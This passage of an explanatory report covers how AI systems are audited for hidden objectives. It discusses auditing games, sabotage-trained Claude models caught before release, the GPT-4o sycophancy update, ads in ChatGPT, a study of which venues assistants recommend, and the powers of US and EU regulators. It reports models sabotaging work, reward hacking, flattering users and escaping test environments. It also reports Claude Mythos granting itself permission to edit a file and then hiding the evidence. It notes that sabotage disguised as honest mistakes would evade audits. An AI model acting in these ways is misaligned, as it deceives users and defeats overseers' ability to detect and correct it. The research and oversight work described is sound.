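The players in an auditing game also know that the model has a hidden objective, whereas someone auditing a commercial model does not know whether it has one. A method that always reports a suspected hidden objective would therefore do well in a game but would raise false alarms in practice.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether background material changes what an automated auditor reports. Petri, the auditor, scored coding agents from 1 to 10 for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. When Petri also received example transcripts from a related test, the scores rose for all four combinations of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of that test, without any transcripts, also raised the scores. The material may have helped the auditor provoke real faults, or it may have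 made the auditor too ready to see them. Either way, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model because they had read different material.

A fair test of auditing has to include harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. A researcher who helps to audit Anthropic's real models before release examined them with an automated agent, using a lighter version of the usual procedure. He sorted all five correctly within two hours, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the others.

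The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three. It had noticed incriminating conversations with the other two, but the averages and summaries of about 2,100 test conversations obscured them. The researcher identified both models by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues say that their saboteurs did not try to hide, and that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. Five models are too few to estimate how often the procedure would wrongly flag a harmless one.

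*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a way to detect a hidden behaviour by training the model a little further on examples of it. An auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour to supply the examples. The paper does not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

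### Audits of models that people use

Anthropic has used several of these tools on models before releasing them. Nobody can score such audits against a known answer, but a finding is more convincing if separate evidence confirms it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this led the auditors to confirming evidence in the training data, where someone had translated questions into English but not their answers. The fault was an accident in the data, however, not a hidden objective.

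In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the tool also found that the model had reasoned about how answers would be graded without writing this down. If a model's behaviour depends on what it predicts a grader will reward, it resembles the planted objective in the Marks game. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a separate incident in which the same model gave itself permission to edit a file, then removed the evidence and called this tidying up. Its internal features included one for concealment, and the step was described as a "cleanup to avoid detection" in the written explanation of its activations. Anthropic said such behaviour was extremely rare. Internal access added evidence of concealment to the record of the model's actions, but a single incident does not establish a lasting goal.

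In both audits, the company that trained the model also built the tools, chose the cases and published the results. Outsiders have done less testing. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for harmful tendencies and published what they found, but they are competitors and neither had legal powers.

### Ranking models

X's ranking model is now a transformer like those behind chatbots, so some of these methods could in principle work on a feed. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer that predicts a user's next choice from earlier ones. They found that the autoencoder's features were easier to interpret than the transformer's raw internal numbers, and adjusting them changed the recommendations. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to make recommenders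 based on similar users' choices adjustable. *SAERec* (2026) uses them to represent what users are looking for.

This research aims to help developers understand and control their own systems. Nobody appears to have planted a hidden preference in a ranking model and asked auditors to find it. X could run such a test by training two copies of its model, one on data altered to favour paying subscribers, and giving both to an auditor without saying which is which.

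The auditor could not use the methods that did best in AuditBench, because a ranking model produces probabilities instead of sentences and has no answer to prefill. Comparing the scores of matched posts would still work, and a sparse autoencoder might too. If one of the autoencoder's features were active mainly for subscribers' posts, the auditor could set that feature to zero and see whether those posts lost their advantage. This experiment would test only the model's predictions, not the weights X applies to them.

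## Chatbots in use: the GPT-4o update and the powers to inspect AI developers

Outsiders who audit a commercial chatbot rarely find out whether their conclusions are correct, but in 2025 OpenAI disclosed almost enough to check them against. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then described how its training and testing had let it through.

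### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller one that followed on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

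According to the second account, OpenAI first trains a model on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then trains the model to produce answers that score highly on several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The signals OpenAI chooses and how it weights them shape the finished model, much as a feed's weights shape what it shows.

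The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This could change which answers the model learns to give, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the existing signals give 0.8 to an honest criticism of a user's business plan and 0.6 to a flattering answer, while users' approval is 0.5 for the criticism and 0.9 for the flattery. If approval has a weight of w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w and 0.6 + 0.9w, which are equal at w = 0.5. At any larger weight, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the existing signals are unchanged.

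OpenAI has not published the real weights. It believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, but it does not say what that signal is. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. The thumbs signal is therefore a likely cause, but OpenAI has not published proof.

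### Why OpenAI launched it

OpenAI tested the update on stored sets of questions and in a live A/B test with a small number of users. The live test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and "usage patterns". The results of both kinds of test looked good. None of OpenAI's pre-launch checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it.

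Another weakness of the live test was that it counted the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just begun to reward in training. A model that has learned to earn approval through flattery should do well on a test that measures approval, so the good result was poor evidence that the answers had become more helpful.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the live test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

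The decision to launch the GPT-4o update is as informative for an audit of objectives as the reward signal, because OpenAI put users' approval ahead of experts' doubts. But this was a single decision and the doubts were vague, so it is weaker evidence of a general rule than the Facebook memo that made launches depend on "meaningful social interactions".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

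### What outsiders could have established alone

Users noticed the flattery without any special access, and OpenAI thanked those who had complained. An auditor could have measured it by saving ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts before and after the update. The prompts might present a weak essay as the user's own in some cases and as a stranger's in others. If praise increased only for the users' own essays, the model had become more flattering and not just more cheerful. The auditor would have had to be saving answers already, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance.

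The cause would have been much harder to find. To an outsider, the flattery could have come from the reward signals, the examples of ideal answers, the system prompt or a deliberate attempt to make people use ChatGPT more. The tendency came from training, and OpenAI's emergency repair only suppressed it by changing the system prompt. An outsider who saw the answers improve on Sunday night might have wrongly blamed the prompt.

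An auditor with access to the model's parameters might have detected a learned preference for agreement. The auditor could have found out about the A/B test, the testers' doubts and the reason for the launch only from documents or staff.

OpenAI chose what to disclose in its account. The account is more credible because OpenAI admitted a mistake, but OpenAI left out the results of the A/B test and did not explain what it meant by "usage patterns". If those patterns included how long or how often people used ChatGPT, OpenAI was judging the update partly by engagement.

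### Claims about engagement and advertising

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) stated more categorically, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

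Both statements could be true of a company that, like Facebook's ranking team, wants people to keep coming back. A user may return because the last answer was helpful or because it was flattering.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) treats time spent and return visits as measures of engagement. It argues that neither necessarily matches helpfulness, since the most useful conversation may be short and need no follow-up. Anthropic had an interest in drawing the contrast, because it was explaining why it would keep advertising out of Claude, a competitor to ChatGPT. Rejecting advertising also removes only one incentive to increase engagement, since a company that sells subscriptions still needs customers to come back.

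OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for US adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. According to OpenAI's *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the Thai edition of its announcement, the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. It labels the ads, keeps them visually separate from the answer, and says they do not influence what ChatGPT tells people. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but published no figures. Trust metrics are a poor test of whether ads influence answers, because users may keep trusting answers that have changed in ways they cannot see.

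The table sets out better evidence for each claim.

| Claim | What outsiders could collect | What only OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|
| It does not optimise for time spent | Whether answers increasingly end with offers that prolong the conversation | Reward signals, and launch decisions on updates that raised time spent but made people less likely to finish their task |
| Return visits show usefulness | Surveys asking returning users whether they got what they came for | The same launch decisions for updates that raised return visits |
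| Ads do not influence answers | How often ChatGPT recommends companies before and after they start advertising | Whether the answering model receives any data about ads, and whether ad revenue affects launches |

To test the advertising claim, an auditor would need a comparison group. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a meal-kit company in 10 per cent of answers about quick dinners before the company starts advertising and in 14 per cent afterwards. Over the same period, the rate for similar companies that do not advertise rises from 10 to 11 per cent. The advertiser's rate has risen by 3 percentage points more than theirs.

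Advertising might have influenced the answers, or the advertiser might have run a wider publicity campaign that ChatGPT found on the web. To tell which, the auditor could repeat the questions from accounts on an ad-free plan. If the advertiser gained just as much there, publicity would be the more likely explanation. But the comparison would not detect any favouritism trained into a model that both plans use.

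A model that never receives data about ads could still be chosen to increase ad revenue. If OpenAI kept an update because it led to more conversations about shopping, which attract more ads, the prospect of revenue would have influenced which model wrote the answers, even though no ad changed any single answer. An auditor could discover this from launch records, but not from tests of individual answers, even perfect ones.

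### Which restaurants assistants recommend

Some researchers have tried to infer what makes an assistant recommend one business over another. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) compared the recommendations of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity with a near-complete list of the 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. Over seven days, Pitenin repeatedly asked the assistants 96 questions and collected 2,208 answers. The questions came from invented customers, such as a remote worker looking for a café with good wifi. Pitenin published the analysis plan before collecting the main data.

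The assistants never recommended 85.6 per cent of the venues. Even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, they left out 72.6 per cent. The study then estimated which features were associated with being recommended and which with being named first.

It expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An odds ratio of 1 means a feature makes no difference. An odds ratio of 1.92 raises a venue's chance from 1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent.

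| Feature | Odds ratio for being recommended | Odds ratio for being named first |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| More reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Lists prices | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| More mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Higher star rating | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.17 |

A high rating therefore did not measurably help a venue get into an answer, but venues that got in were more likely to come first if their rating was high. This may explain an apparent conflict with a hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, which Pitenin describes. They gave twelve language models a choice between hotels with randomly assigned features, and a top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points. The models were given the hotels to choose from, whereas a real assistant first has to find venues on the web, where it can more easily find one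 that appears in many places.

Pitenin also asked whether venues are more likely to be named in the answers if they appear in a public list of places from Foursquare, a location data company. An early analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.70, which suggested a strong advantage. But the program that matched names in the answers to venues had made errors, and these were related to whether a venue was in the Foursquare data. After Pitenin corrected the matching, the odds ratio fell to 0.84, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.13. The interval includes 1, so the corrected result shows no detectable effect.

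Errors in the auditor's matching software can look like a preference of the assistants. In an invented example, assistants recommend 20 of 100 listed venues and 20 of 100 unlisted ones, so the true odds ratio is 1. If the software fails to recognise 2 of the recommended listed venues and 8 of the recommended unlisted ones, the auditor counts 18 and 12, and the odds ratio becomes (18 ÷ 82) ÷ (12 ÷ 88), or about 1.6.

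The study contained a second error of this kind, which made venues that listed their opening hours seem less likely to be recommended. Pitenin had added 70 venues to the list after searching for names that the assistants had mentioned, and that search had not collected opening hours. The assistants had, almost by definition, recommended these venues, so missing hours were associated with being recommended. Pitenin discarded the result.

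An auditor who asks a question only once can also draw the wrong conclusion. When Pitenin repeated a question to the same assistant, on average 22 to 45 per cent of the venues named in either of two answers appeared in both. Answers two weeks apart differed no more than answers from the same week, so the variation seems to be random rather than the result of changes to the systems.

These results do not show that any developer chose to favour businesses with websites, because an assistant built only to give helpful answers would produce a similar pattern if it relied on web searches. Better-run restaurants may also be more likely to have a website and to attract attention elsewhere. The study used the companies' programming interfaces, not their consumer apps, so it provides no evidence on whether ChatGPT's ads affect its answers.

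Pitenin's employer, Norly, paid for the study and sells tools meant to make hospitality businesses more visible to AI. The advice to build up an online presence suits that business. But the published plan limited how much the analysis could be adjusted, and the study reports that Norly's own hypothesis about Foursquare failed.

### What US authorities can ask

OpenAI disclosed its reward signal and launch decision voluntarily. Several authorities can now demand information from AI developers, though most of their powers concern safety procedures.

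| Measure | Does it reach objectives? | Protection of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission orders, 2025 | Partly, through questions about engagement | The agency may not publish them |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | No, it covers catastrophic risks | Companies may redact them from published documents |
| White House accord, 2026 | No, it covers internal controls | Nothing compels disclosure |
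| AI Act, Article 91 | Yes, through required technical documentation | The Commission must keep them confidential |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Indirectly, through tests of the model | The same |
| Digital Services Act | Partly, through risks to society | Confidential to the Commission; companies can object to researchers' requests |

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Among other things, it asked how the companies make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children.

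The question about engagement comes closest to an audit of objectives. But a company could answer it with figures for subscriptions and advertising, and the FTC would still not know whether the company chooses which model to launch based on engagement. To learn that, the agency would have to ask for reward signals and the results of rejected tests.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios described the subject as AI safety, so the investigation may not cover what the companies train their chatbots to increase.

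California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they use outside assessors. A company could comply fully without disclosing that it rewards its chatbot for thumbs-up ratings.

The White House accord is weaker still, because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is not binding, an auditor would need the company's consent to see launch records.

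### The AI Act and the purpose of a model

The EU's AI Act is more useful for this kind of audit because it requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation for the authorities. Annex XI lists the contents, including the main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers of some open-source models are exempt.

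Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and further information it needs to check compliance. Its AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If the powers had existed in April 2025, officials could have asked whether OpenAI's documentation mentioned the thumbs signal. They would have had a weaker claim to the A/B results and the testers' doubts, because these concern the decision to launch a product rather than the design of the model.

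Companies write this documentation themselves, so it has the same weakness as their explanations under the DSA. However, the AI Act's penalties give companies less reason to conceal a document than the DSA's do, because withholding information carries the same maximum fine as breaching the other duties on general-purpose models. That maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

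One set of the European Commission's first requests under the AI Act concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients. It also asked more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data how they were complying with copyright rules. As far as anyone has reported, none of these first requests concerned objectives.

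Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, but Euractiv reported them on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The date of 24 August in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is therefore more likely.

It is less clear whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says the AI Office's requests are legally binding in general, but that a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to the underlying model. The company risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading reply. If the same rule applied in August, the first requests were less forceful than the headlines suggested.

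Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when the information it has received is insufficient or when it needs to investigate the most serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Experts could use this access to measure sycophancy or look for a hidden objective, but they would still need documents to learn whether the developer intended what they found.

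After models escaped from their test environments, the Commission said it was building secure environments of its own to test advanced models (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. These plans are about dangerous behaviour, so a chatbot that flatters its users would probably not be the first model tested.

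### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

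The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which leaves it unclear how much of the service the designation covers. The Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that can answer questions and search the web (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*), but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI also has to assess. Even if it does not, they say, OpenAI would have to consider how the model selects, ranks and cites its sources.

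Another open question is whether a chatbot contains a recommender system in the legal sense, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* points out. If personalised answers count as recommendations, OpenAI may have to offer a version that does not rely on profiling users. An auditor could then ask both versions the same questions and see how personalisation changes the answers.

The designation will also help outsiders test the claim about advertising. OpenAI will have to publish an archive of the ads it shows, so an auditor could find the date each company began to advertise, which is needed for the meal-kit comparison.

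Vetted researchers will also be able to request non-public data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, already has such access to study whether Google's AI-generated summaries take readers away from news sites. A researcher studying ChatGPT could ask for the A/B test results of an update, arguing that flattery may harm users' mental well-being. OpenAI could object that the results contain trade secrets, or that conversations without a web search are not part of the service the Commission designated.
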